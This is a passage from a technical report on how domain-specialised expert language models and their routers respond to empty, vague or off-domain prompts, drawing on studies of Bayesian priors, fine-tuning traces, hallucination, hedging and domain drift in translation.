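An older post about Google's Gemini, *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, shows a milder case. The model completed a Spanish exercise, added a message congratulating itself on its correct answers, and went on to the next exercise.

The cause could lie in the model or in the software around it. Dwyer at first blamed the software for labelling the model's internal text as the user's. In a later update to *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he said people had seen similar problems with other models and interfaces, often in very long conversations. A commenter on Young's post suspected a failure of the role markers. The visible "Human:" is some evidence for this, because if the model wrote it as ordinary text, software that checks only for the template's own end marker would not stop the output there.

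Models may also invent a missing system prompt. One user of Amazon's Bedrock service opened its test page for GPT-OSS, left the system prompt blank, and in one conversation got replies in the character of a humble farmer. The user first accused Amazon of adding hidden prompts, but after discussing it with others concluded that Amazon had probably supplied no system prompt and that the model had made one up. This is an inference, since nobody in the account inspected the tokens that reached the model. This explanation would fit the mechanism if GPT-OSS's training conversations usually began with system prompts.

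### What this predicts for a domain expert

Suppose a developer trains a chat expert only on chemistry questions and answers. If its input ends with an open user turn, the expert should usually write a chemistry question and, if generation continues, answer it. No one seems to have published a test of this prediction on an expert from a modular system.

The closest evidence comes from specialised models outside such systems. Xu and colleagues print one request generated by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, and one by Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model. The first was for a Python function that extracts the domains from email addresses, and the second was about the area of an enlarged rectangle. Both requests matched the model's specialty, but two chosen examples can't show how often that happens.

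Barbero and colleagues generated far more text, 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, and report that the model "very consistently" wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer. However, they prompted the model with the opening of its own template, which describes a user asking a question and ends with a line introducing a problem. A model without the specialised training might also have written a problem next.

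System prompts complicate tests of the prediction. When Xu and colleagues told a general Llama model that it was an assistant for mathematics, it wrote mathematics questions without any change to its training. A system prompt about chemistry might likewise lead a chemistry expert to write chemistry questions. A tester would learn little from those questions about the effect of specialisation without removing the prompt or giving the same one to the seed model.

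The prediction is weaker for a blank message in a complete template, where the expert has to write a reply. Without a template, questions are likely only if the expert's training documents often open with them, as exam papers do. If the expert writes questions, some may closely match its training data, as OLMo 2's did. That would be a privacy problem for an organisation that trained it on confidential questions.

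## Why does an expert turn to its own subject, and why does it sound certain?

An expert trained on chemistry papers starts out far more likely to write about chemistry than about any other subject. A prompt can change that only if it contains enough evidence for another subject. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the amount needed.

### Prior odds over subjects

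Suppose an expert can write about only two subjects, chemistry and law, and writes about chemistry 98% of the time when it has no prompt. Its *prior odds* for chemistry are then 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. A prompt *x* changes them to

$$\frac{P(\text{chemistry}\mid x)}{P(\text{law}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{chemistry})}{P(\text{law})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{chemistry})}{P(x\mid\text{law})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the prompt's words appear in the two kinds of text. If one legal document in 100 opens with "In this case," and one chemistry paper in 1,000 does, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of law.

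| Prompt | Favours law by | Odds for chemistry afterwards | Chance of chemistry | Chance of chemistry if the prior odds were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Vague: "In this case," | 10 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 83% | 9% |
| Clear: "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | 1,000 to 1 | 0.049 to 1 | 5% | 0.1% |

An empty prompt fits both subjects equally well, so it leaves the prior odds unchanged. The vague prompt favours law, but the expert writes about chemistry five times in six. A prompt has to favour law by more than 49 to 1 before law becomes the likelier subject. Two independent hints of 10 to 1 would together favour law by 100 to 1 and reduce the probability of chemistry to 33%. In this example, the gap between the expert and an evenly balanced model is largest on the vague prompt, at 74 percentage points.

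The 98% figure is invented. Nobody seems to have measured the actual figure for a cluster-trained expert, and the general models in Kwon and Zou's samples spread their output over far more subjects.

This reasoning has some theoretical support. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies it to prompts with worked examples, from which a model would infer a hidden concept. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) extends the idea to topics. If word order didn't matter, predicting the next word would be equivalent to inferring which mixture of topics had produced the text. Word order does matter, so the equivalence is only approximate, but a text's topic depends on word order much less than its grammar does.

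Real experts will differ from the example in at least two ways. First, specialised training changes the likelihoods as well as the prior. Kumaresan's specialists became worse at predicting text outside their domains, so an expert may also underestimate how strongly a legal phrase points to law. Second, a chat expert can ask what the user wants instead of choosing one of its subjects.

### How the first words settle the subject

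A base model's subject isn't fixed when it starts generating from an empty prompt. Each word it samples then counts as evidence about the subject, just as a word from the user would.

Suppose the chemistry expert's first words are "Synthesis of", and that these words are 20 times as likely in a chemistry text as in a legal one. The odds that the text is chemistry rise from 49:1 to 980:1, a probability of 99.9%. In about two runs in a hundred, the expert will start a legal text instead, perhaps with "The plaintiff". If those words are 1,000 times as likely in a legal text as in a chemistry one, the chance of chemistry falls to 5%, and a few more legal words push it close to zero.

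Sampling doesn't make the expert's own subject more common overall. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the updated probability, averaged over every possible next word *w*, equals the probability before that word:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{chemistry}\mid w)=P(\text{chemistry})$$

Over many runs, 98% of the texts will still be about chemistry. But each text soon becomes almost certain to stay on one subject, so it reads as a coherent article rather than a mixture of subjects.

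A low temperature makes the favoured subject more common. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. If the first token alone decided the subject, a temperature of 0.5 would square the odds, from 49 to 1 up to 2,401 to 1, and the legal texts would almost disappear.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a related effect using *entropy*, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain. When the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continued web text at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, entropy fell as the text went on, because predictable tokens accumulated in the context and made later tokens more predictable.

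They then added single tokens to fixed contexts and found an approximately linear relationship:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Here *H* is the entropy before the token, Δ*H* is the change after it, and *S* is how surprising the token was. A token less surprising than expected lowers the entropy. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for the chat model without its template, but strongly negative for the chat model inside its template. Inside the template, even a token as surprising as expected made the next prediction more certain.

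A model continuing from its own earlier words can also make claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false explanation. When the researchers asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Both models are old, and the study concerned factual errors, not the choice of subject. Still, the same mechanism would keep a chemistry expert writing about chemistry once it had started, even though nobody had asked about it.

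*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a newer case with inputs much closer to an empty prompt. The inputs were short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request. Models often wrote that the string was unreadable and named a sensible response, such as asking for clarification, but then kept generating. Some looped, and some invented a task. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate extreme behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

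### Chat models may choose a topic before writing

G. and Lindsey also found signs that a chat model settles on a topic before writing its first word. They gave a chat model and its base version eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. On every prompt, the chat model covered fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common topic more often.

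Popularity alone could explain that result, so a second test is more informative. The researchers had the chat model describe haggis, kept its first few words, "Haggis is", and used them to start further answers. The chat model's later predictions were less certain when these words followed the open question about food than when they followed the request to describe haggis. This suggests that the imposed opening conflicted with a topic the model had already selected. The base model showed the opposite pattern, presumably because it had not yet selected a topic and the opening narrowed the options.

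In a third test, the chat model had to report whether the researchers had supplied the start of its answer. The researchers let it choose a food freely, then replaced its stored internal representation of the open question with that of the haggis request. The model then wrongly reported that they had supplied the opening. The swap worked in all eight subject areas, though not at every point in the answer where they tried it. Information about the intended topic therefore seems to be stored with the prompt, where the model can later compare it with the answer.

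If chat experts work the same way, a chemistry expert could be committed to chemistry before it writes the first word of its reply. But G. and Lindsey tested no domain experts, and all their prompts named a category, such as food or sport, which gives a model more information than a blank message does.

### Narrow training shifts a model even on unrelated text

By Bayes' rule, the log of the new odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. If specialisation mainly changes the prior, it should therefore add a constant to the log odds of the expert's subject, whatever the text. Researchers have found something like this inside narrowly trained models.

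*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice in one area, such as risky investments, and six had trained on a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

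The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. They averaged the difference in *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They then added a scaled version of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests.

One request was for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model trained on risky investments began "Triple the risk to make returns?", and a model trained on false baking facts wrote about a method for cakes. A language model acting as an automated investigator used these results to identify the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without them, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 chances to question each model. The subject was much easier to find in the activations than in normal conversation, so a strong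 trace does not necessarily cause obvious drift when the prompt is clear.

To test what the trace does, the researchers reset the activations along its direction to the original model's values. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than in a control. They interpret the trace as *overfitting*, because every training document shared one concept and the model could lower its training error by always representing that concept. This is close to a raised prior, though they did not test the Bayesian account itself.

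*Diff Mining* finds similar shifts in next-token scores without adding anything to the activations. For each token *v* in the vocabulary and each context *x*, it subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^{v}(x)=\ell^{v}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^{v}_{\text{original}}(x)$$

It then counts which tokens gain most across many unrelated texts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, these included "Cake", the Chinese word for baking, and fragments in capital letters that matched the headings of the training documents. A gain of 4.6 multiplies a token's odds by about 100, but a token that starts with a probability of one in a billion still almost never appears. The shift matters most when the context leaves many continuations open, as an empty prompt does.

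*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially. With 80,000 added, the output after the intervention was almost no more similar to the fine-tuning data than normal output was. Mixing is therefore also a possible remedy. A cluster of chemistry papers probably falls between the unmixed and mixed data, since its documents share a subject but don't all repeat the same few claims.

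The closest evidence on broader domains comes from three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a small model that accepts images, which other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and remote-sensing images. Their training examples varied more, and the traces were almost absent. Even so, when asked "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, they often described one that matched their specialty, whereas the original model typically refused. This is direct evidence that domain-tuned models drift to their own subject when content is missing, but it comes from an informal check with no reported rate. The word "image" may also have acted as a cue, because the models' specialised training consisted of questions about images.

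### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

A raised prior explains the choice of subject but not why an expert gives a definite answer to a question beyond its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the original model doesn't know. The model can't easily learn to derive those answers from the questions, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what such answers usually look like. The result is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

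$$P_{\text{blind}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the answer or reward attached to training example *i*, and 𝓛 is the training error. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would move towards this guess as new questions became less familiar.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in two ways. One training set spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

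The same happened with short written answers. As questions became less familiar, a model trained to give the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned to random questions did not use the phrase more often on unfamiliar ones.

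Reinforcement learning produced a similar default. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. Guessing among four options therefore earns, on average,

$$0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$$

When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained.

If a chemistry expert's training answers always gave an exact melting point, even for compounds the seed model knew nothing about, then by this account the expert should also give exact melting points for other obscure compounds. But Kang and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of questions about unfamiliar facts. A legal question sent to a chemistry expert differs in subject and perhaps in form. They describe that as a separate case, in which models tend to produce nonsense.

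*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like a network's training data, its predictions often move towards a constant, which is close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a chemistry expert, that guess would be a typical piece of chemistry. However, Kang and colleagues point out that this work concerns networks without general pretraining. An expert copied from a seed model has broader knowledge to draw on.

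No later study seems to repeat Kang's experiment with off-domain prompts, but two recent ones are similar. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small chat models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no questions. Some of these models then carried the training format over to unrelated questions about dangerous activities, giving one-word or one-letter replies that made no sense there. The researchers didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar training examples, so the result supports the general idea of a default but not Kang's specific explanation.

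*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives some evidence that narrow training does not make a model more certain everywhere. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice opinion questions, a model spread its probability more widely across the options (higher entropy) and gave fewer correct answers on almost all of 15 other topics. A reader might not notice this uncertainty, because a model that splits its probability evenly over four options still prints just one letter. Kang's first model did the same on unfamiliar questions.

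### Predictable text can be irrelevant or false

A high token probability means that a token is predictable from the text before it. The probability of a whole text *y* after a prompt *x* combines two things:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\text{subject}}P(\text{subject}\mid x)\,P(y\mid \text{subject},x)$$

The second factor measures how typical the text is of its subject, and it accounts for much of the fluency readers perceive. "The mixture was stirred at room temperature" is a typical sentence in a chemistry paper. Once a chemistry expert has begun such a paper, it may give that sentence a high probability, even though the user sent a blank message and no mixture exists. Neither factor measures whether the user wanted chemistry or whether the statement is true.

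Chat training raises token probabilities further. In G. and Lindsey's measurements, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text without a template, equivalent to choosing among roughly 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively. The model was almost certain of most tokens in its own answers, so a high probability for any one of them is little evidence that it is true.

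Token probabilities contain some information about truth. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares the entropy of tokens in accurate and made-up answers across 80 combinations of model and dataset. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of them, but the median effect size was only 0.192 standard deviations. If both distributions were bell-shaped with the same spread, someone shown one token's entropy from each kind of answer could tell which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a more controlled setting, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that a model was less confident in details it invented about people absent from its training data than in details about people it had learned. Software might use such a signal to detect errors, but readers can't see it in the printed text.

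The most probable token can also belong to a less probable answer. Suppose a model gives a saint's name a total probability of 0.45, with 0.15 each on "Saint", "St" and the first letter of the name. If a wrong answer has 0.25 on a single token, software that picks the most probable token will start the wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) documents such cases in nine chat models. In 16% to 47% of their wrong answers, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model began its answer. In most of these cases, the first token fit the correct answer and the model went wrong later in the phrase.

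### How often models express doubt

A model could still warn the user in words that it is uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisive an answer sounded with how consistently the model gave it. It measured consistency by drawing 20 more answers to each question and calculating the share that did not contradict the first. With ordinary instructions, none of the Gemini and GPT models tested expressed any uncertainty, even when their repeated answers disagreed. When asked to hedge with phrases such as "I think", the models sometimes did, but their hedges matched their consistency poorly.

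In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on incomplete questions, which are closer to the subject of this report. They gave five general models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

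| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Hedged, among wrong answers | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The models answered about two-thirds of the incomplete questions, and only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was too rare and uneven to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably. It scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

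Answers with "no hedge" were mostly plain statements, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedges and questions. The incomplete questions still asked for something specific, so the 33.7% can't be used to estimate how often a model would ask for clarification after a blank message.

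Sadi and colleagues tested general models rather than domain experts, and found a higher error rate on specialist questions (57.4%) than on general ones (34.0%). A domain expert might hedge less than those models if it was trained on textbooks and reference answers, which mostly state facts plainly, or more if it was trained on research papers, which often use words like "may" and "suggests". In either case, a chemistry expert would hedge about claims within chemistry, such as the yield of a reaction, and not about whether the user had asked about chemistry.

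Repeating the prompt would not expose that error. If an expert responds to a blank message with chemistry 98 times in 100, a test based on agreement between repeated answers would count its choice of subject as confident.

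## What happens when the prompt has content from another domain?

A question about a rental deposit gives a chemistry expert much more information than a blank message does. Whether the expert can use it depends on how much of the seed model's general ability it kept after specialised training. Researchers have mostly measured this by how well experts predict text from other domains, and the results range from almost no loss to more than double the perplexity.

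### Lightly specialised experts

Kumaresan made three copies of Pythia-410M, a small general model, and trained each for 2,000 steps on a different kind of text: Python code, science exam questions with supporting passages, or books of fiction. Kumaresan kept the first four of the model's 24 layers fixed during training, then tested every copy on unseen text from all three domains. The table gives the *loss* (the logarithm of perplexity) and its change from the original model.

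| Model | Code | Science | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 |
| Code expert | 1.879 (−10.0%) | 2.909 (+0.6%) | 2.977 (+0.1%) |
| Science expert | 2.174 (+4.1%) | 2.557 (−11.6%) | 3.061 (+2.9%) |
| Fiction expert | 2.102 (+0.7%) | 2.890 (−0.1%) | 2.219 (−25.4%) |

The code expert predicts fiction almost exactly as well as the seed model does. The science expert declined the most. Its loss on code is about 4% higher than the seed's, which makes its perplexity about 9% higher. Kumaresan writes that all three experts became worse outside their domains, but the fiction expert's result on science is practically unchanged.

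The fiction expert also improved the most on its own text, so a large gain there doesn't have to mean a large loss on other text. The science expert may have lost more on other text because its training data was so uniform, with one exam question after another, but Kumaresan did not test this.

Each of these experts trained on only about 8 million tokens (2,000 steps of 8 sequences, with 512 tokens per sequence), compared with about 2.6 billion for each of the 32 cluster-trained experts described below. Kumaresan reports that loss on other domains rose throughout training, so longer training would probably have raised it further.

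Training an expert for too long can also make it worse in its own domain. The combined system's improvement over the seed peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps and fell to 14.7% by 20,000. Its router almost always picked the right expert, so the experts had probably become worse on text from their own domains. Keeping four layers fixed limited the fall, leaving a 17.0% improvement after 20,000 steps.

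The seed model also affects how much an expert changes. Kumaresan's Pythia seeds had completed only 7% of their original training, which left a lot of room for change. When the seed was a fully trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the experts improved on their own text by only 3.2% on average. Experts built on a fully trained seed may therefore change less on all text, including text from other domains, though these figures cover only the experts' own domains.

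### Experts trained on clusters

In their experiments with automatically found clusters, Gururangan and colleagues compared 32 experts trained on web pages. They tested each expert on 200 unseen documents from every cluster and calculated a ratio:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{\text{perplexity of expert } i \text{ on cluster } j}{\text{perplexity of expert } j \text{ on cluster } j}$$

Every expert did best on its own cluster. The experts that transferred well came from clusters with generic vocabulary, such as "just", "like" and "love". Two experts did poorly on all other clusters. One came from a cluster about websites ("site", "page", "search"), and the other from a cluster about phones and apps whose top words also included "casino".

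This ratio compares an expert with the local specialist, not with the seed, so it doesn't measure forgetting. It rises when expert *i* gets worse or when expert *j* gets better. In Kumaresan's figures, the code expert's perplexity on fiction is 2.1 times the fiction expert's, but this is because the fiction expert improved, and the code expert had forgotten almost nothing about fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues compared experts with the seed on six classification tasks, using a system of 16 experts. With only the best-matching expert active, average accuracy was 65.4%, against 65.3% for the seed, but accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others. It rose from 57.2% to 62.9% for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, and fell from 65.1% to 56.4% for detecting hate speech in tweets, where guessing would give 50%.

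A single model trained further on the whole web corpus, without clusters, also dropped to 60.9% on the tweets, so roughly half of the decline came with the new corpus rather than the division into clusters. The researchers suspected *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites older abilities. But the tweet test is erratic, and a general model five times as large scored 39.6%, well below chance.

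### Experts with no general seed

DEMix shows what happens when experts have no general model to start from, because its developers trained the whole network from random initial values. On the eight sources absent from training, Gururangan and colleagues compared several ways of using the largest version:

| Method | Average perplexity on unseen sources |
|---|---|
| Best single expert for each source | 21.1 |
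| Equal average of all eight experts | 20.1 |
| Ordinary model without experts | 17.8 |
| Weighted mixture of experts | 17.0 |

The single-expert figure is a best case, because the researchers tried all eight experts on each source and kept the best result. It is still 19% worse than the ordinary model's. On the training domains, where each text went to the expert for its domain, both scored 13.8. Relying on one expert therefore worsened results only when no expert matched the text.

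The researchers also switched off one expert at a time in a smaller version and tested the other seven on its domain. With the court-opinions expert off, perplexity on court opinions rose from 8.9 to 20.9. The remaining experts did only slightly better than a model trained without any court opinions, which scored 22.7.

Experts trained on general web text and news articles transferred fairly well to other domains, but the medical expert did not. Experts tended to do better on domains that shared more two-word sequences with their own, but the correlation was only 0.40, so this overlap accounts for about a sixth of the variation.

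DEMix also measures forgetting. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on COVID-19 papers or old books, it became steadily worse on its original domains. Adding a new expert and leaving everything else fixed avoided this for the system as a whole, since the old experts did not change. The new expert itself may still be poor at other subjects, which matters if a router sends it the wrong prompt.

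### Why perplexity can't show a change of subject

In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token of an existing text and always sees the correct earlier tokens. In a legal text, it therefore keeps seeing legal words, however badly it predicted them. When an expert writes its own answer, only the prompt keeps it on the subject, and an early chemistry word can lead to more chemistry words.

Averaging over tokens can also hide an important change at a single token. The code expert's loss on fiction rose by just 0.0029 per token, which adds up to about 1.5 over a 512-token passage. If the whole increase fell on one token, that token's probability would shrink by a factor of 4.4, for example from 90% to 20%. If that token determined the subject of the text, the expert would usually switch to a different subject, even though its perplexity was almost the same as the seed's. Nothing suggests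 that this happened, but the average loss can't rule it out.

Perplexity can also make an expert seem less capable than it is. Its perplexity on legal text may rise because the citation style or sentence structure was uncommon in its training data, even if it could still answer the landlord question correctly.

### Translation as a test of staying on the subject

Translation is a cleaner test because the source sentence determines what the output should be about. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English model only on medical text, using 1.1 million sentence pairs. They then gave it legal text, software text, the Koran and film subtitles.

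One subtitle meant "But be subtle about it", but the model's translation began "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". The translation is fluent and typical of the training data, but unrelated to the source.

One of the researchers rated 100 translations per domain to find out how common such outputs were, without knowing which system had produced each one. On average, 35% of the translations of text from other domains were at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source, compared with 2% for medical text. Human translations mixed into the sample received the same label 2% of the time, so the medical figure may be due to rating error alone. The 35% may include some translations that were wrong but still on the right subject, so the share that replaced the source with unrelated content could be lower.

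Müller and colleagues also tested an older kind of system, which translates phrase by phrase and has to account for every part of the source. Outside medicine, the older system scored 11.8 and the neural one 11.7 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. But only 4% of the older system's translations were fluent and wrong, because most of its errors were visible as broken English. The BLEU scores therefore don't show the difference that matters most to a reader who can't check the source.

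The difficulty of the text explains only part of the decline, since a neural model trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on the same four kinds of text. Unknown words don't fully explain it either. About a fifth of the words were new to the medical model in both the software text and the Koran, but it did much better on the software text.

Other models have shown the same pattern. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), a neural system translated a sentence meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", presumably after training on the Koran, one of the study's five domains. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports translations that were fluent but unrelated to the source for 33–35% of sentences from other domains and 1–2% of sentences from the training domain.

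The 2020 study also tested a possible cause, which is that translation models normally learn to predict each word from the correct earlier words and aren't trained to continue from their own mistakes. Training a model on scores for whole translations it had produced significantly reduced the share of unrelated output. This supports the idea that part of the problem arises during generation, where a perplexity test can't detect it.

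These translation models had no general pretraining, so an expert copied from a broadly trained seed model should do better. *Salute the Classic* (2024) studied a closer case, large language models fine-tuned for translation in one domain. The decline could still be severe, reaching 40 BLEU points when a model fine-tuned on the Koran translated legal text.

The errors it describes are often subtler than the pharmacokinetics sentence. A model fine-tuned on medical text translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "accident" instead of "crime". It was still translating the source but chose a word common in medicine, which is easier to miss than a complete change of subject. The examples show types of error but not how often they occur.

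*Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) notes that domain mismatch also lowers the quality of automatic translation evaluation, with or without a human translation for comparison. For text outside a model's domain, hand ratings like Müller's are therefore more informative than a drop in an automatic score.

### Lost knowledge, ignored instructions and replaced subjects

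An expert can fail on an off-domain prompt in different ways, which need different explanations. The table uses the example of the chemistry expert being asked "Can my landlord keep my deposit?"

| Failure | Possible reply | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of knowledge | An answer about rental deposits that gets the rules wrong | Prediction and test scores of domain experts |
| Loss of instruction following | The single letter "B" | Fine-tuned chat models that kept their training format |
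| Replacement of the subject | A paragraph on copper deposits on an electrode | Translation models trained on one domain |

A wrong answer counts as lost knowledge only if the seed model could have answered correctly. Kumaresan compared three experts with their seed, using a larger seed of 1 billion parameters. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the seed scored 60.2% and the experts scored between 56.4% and 58.6%. With 500 questions per test, differences of this size could be partly chance, but all three experts scored below the seed.

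An expert can also become better at predicting the wording of questions and passages in its domain without becoming better at answering the questions. The larger science expert's loss on science text was 9.4% lower than the seed's, but it answered 65.8% of questions correctly on a test from the same collection as its training text, compared with 68.4% for the seed.

Instruction following needs separate tests, because the experts in these experiments were base models with no chat training to lose. The best evidence comes from the chat models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned, some of which gave one-letter replies to unrelated questions. Such a model may still process the question correctly and contain the information needed to answer it. Fine-tuning has changed the form of its replies, and a perplexity test on legal documents wouldn't reveal that.

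An expert can also switch to its own subject even when it retains the knowledge needed to answer the prompt. If the chemistry expert responds to a question about a tenancy deposit by writing about copper deposits, but correctly answers a more explicit question about tenancy law, it has misinterpreted the first question. Kumaresan and both of Gururangan's teams measured predictions and short test answers, not open-ended replies, so their results can't show how often their experts would do this.

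### Vague questions and specialist terms

An off-domain prompt may also be vague, which makes it harder to tell whether the domain or the wording caused a bad answer. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined such features in 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets. They tested GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI.

For each question, they generated six paraphrases, had GPT-4o answer them, and compared the answers with the reference answer. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. In a separate step, a language model labelled features of the question, such as whether it lacked a necessary time, place or name.

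The researchers then related these features to the risk level with an ordinal regression:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y>k)}{\Pr(Y\le k)}=\sum_f \beta_f x_f-\tau_k$$

Here *Y* is the risk level, *x<sub>f</sub>* records feature *f* of the question, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the threshold between two levels. The *odds ratio*, *e*<sup>β<sub>f</sub></sup>, is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of a higher risk level.

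| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specificity | 2.38 |
| Uses domain-specific terms | 1.00 |
| Has a clear, verifiable answer | 0.33 |

If a specific question had a 25% chance of being risky, an otherwise similar but unspecific one would have about a 44% chance. Specialist terms made almost no difference overall, and Watson and colleagues describe the effect of these terms as mixed across datasets.

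The near-zero result concerns specialist vocabulary in questions put to GPT-4o, a general model with no single domain, so it doesn't mean that experts are safe outside their domains. A legal term that GPT-4o handles easily could still be unfamiliar to a chemistry expert.

The figure for vague questions also needs caution. Watson and colleagues only observed existing questions, so they can't establish that vagueness caused the errors. These odds ratios also come from a version of the regression that doesn't adjust for dataset or question format, although the direction of the effect held when they left out each dataset in turn. Some "errors" may be reasonable answers to another reading of the question. Someone who asks "Tell me about Tesla" may mean the company or its shares, and a reference answer can cover only one.

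## How does a router choose an expert, and what does it choose for an empty prompt?

In most of the experiments on off-domain text, researchers chose which expert received each text. In a working system, a router chooses, and it has to pick an expert even if the prompt gives no evidence about its subject. Its choice then depends on how it calculates its scores.

If the experts are whole models, the router assigns each one a weight. Gururangan and colleagues write the combined prediction in this form:

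$$p(v\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j(x)\,p_j(v\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *v* is a possible next token, *p<sub>j</sub>* is expert *j*'s prediction, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1. A router that picks a single expert gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0.

| Router | Basis for the weights | Result for a zero-length prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | A stored prior, and how well each expert predicts the prompt | The stored prior |
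| Prediction scores without a prior | How well each expert predicts the prompt | Equal weights, or an undefined value |
| Small scoring models | How well a small model for each expert predicts the prompt | A tie |
| Distance to clusters | The words in the prompt | One fixed set of weights, or an undefined value |
| Classifier | A trained or instructed model's label for the prompt | Whatever label the blank text produces |
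| Linear gate | The model's internal state at each token | Fixed scores for the start token or template |

The last column follows from the formulas and doesn't come from tests on real systems.

### Bayes' rule with a stored prior

Branch-Train-Merge treats a text's domain as unknown and infers it from how well each expert predicts the text. With *D* standing for the domain, expert *j* receives the weight

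$$w_j(x)=\frac{P(D=j)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p_j(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{m}P(D=m)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p_m(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with the likelihoods now coming from separate experts.

For an empty prompt, *t* is zero. A product with no factors equals 1, so the likelihoods drop out:

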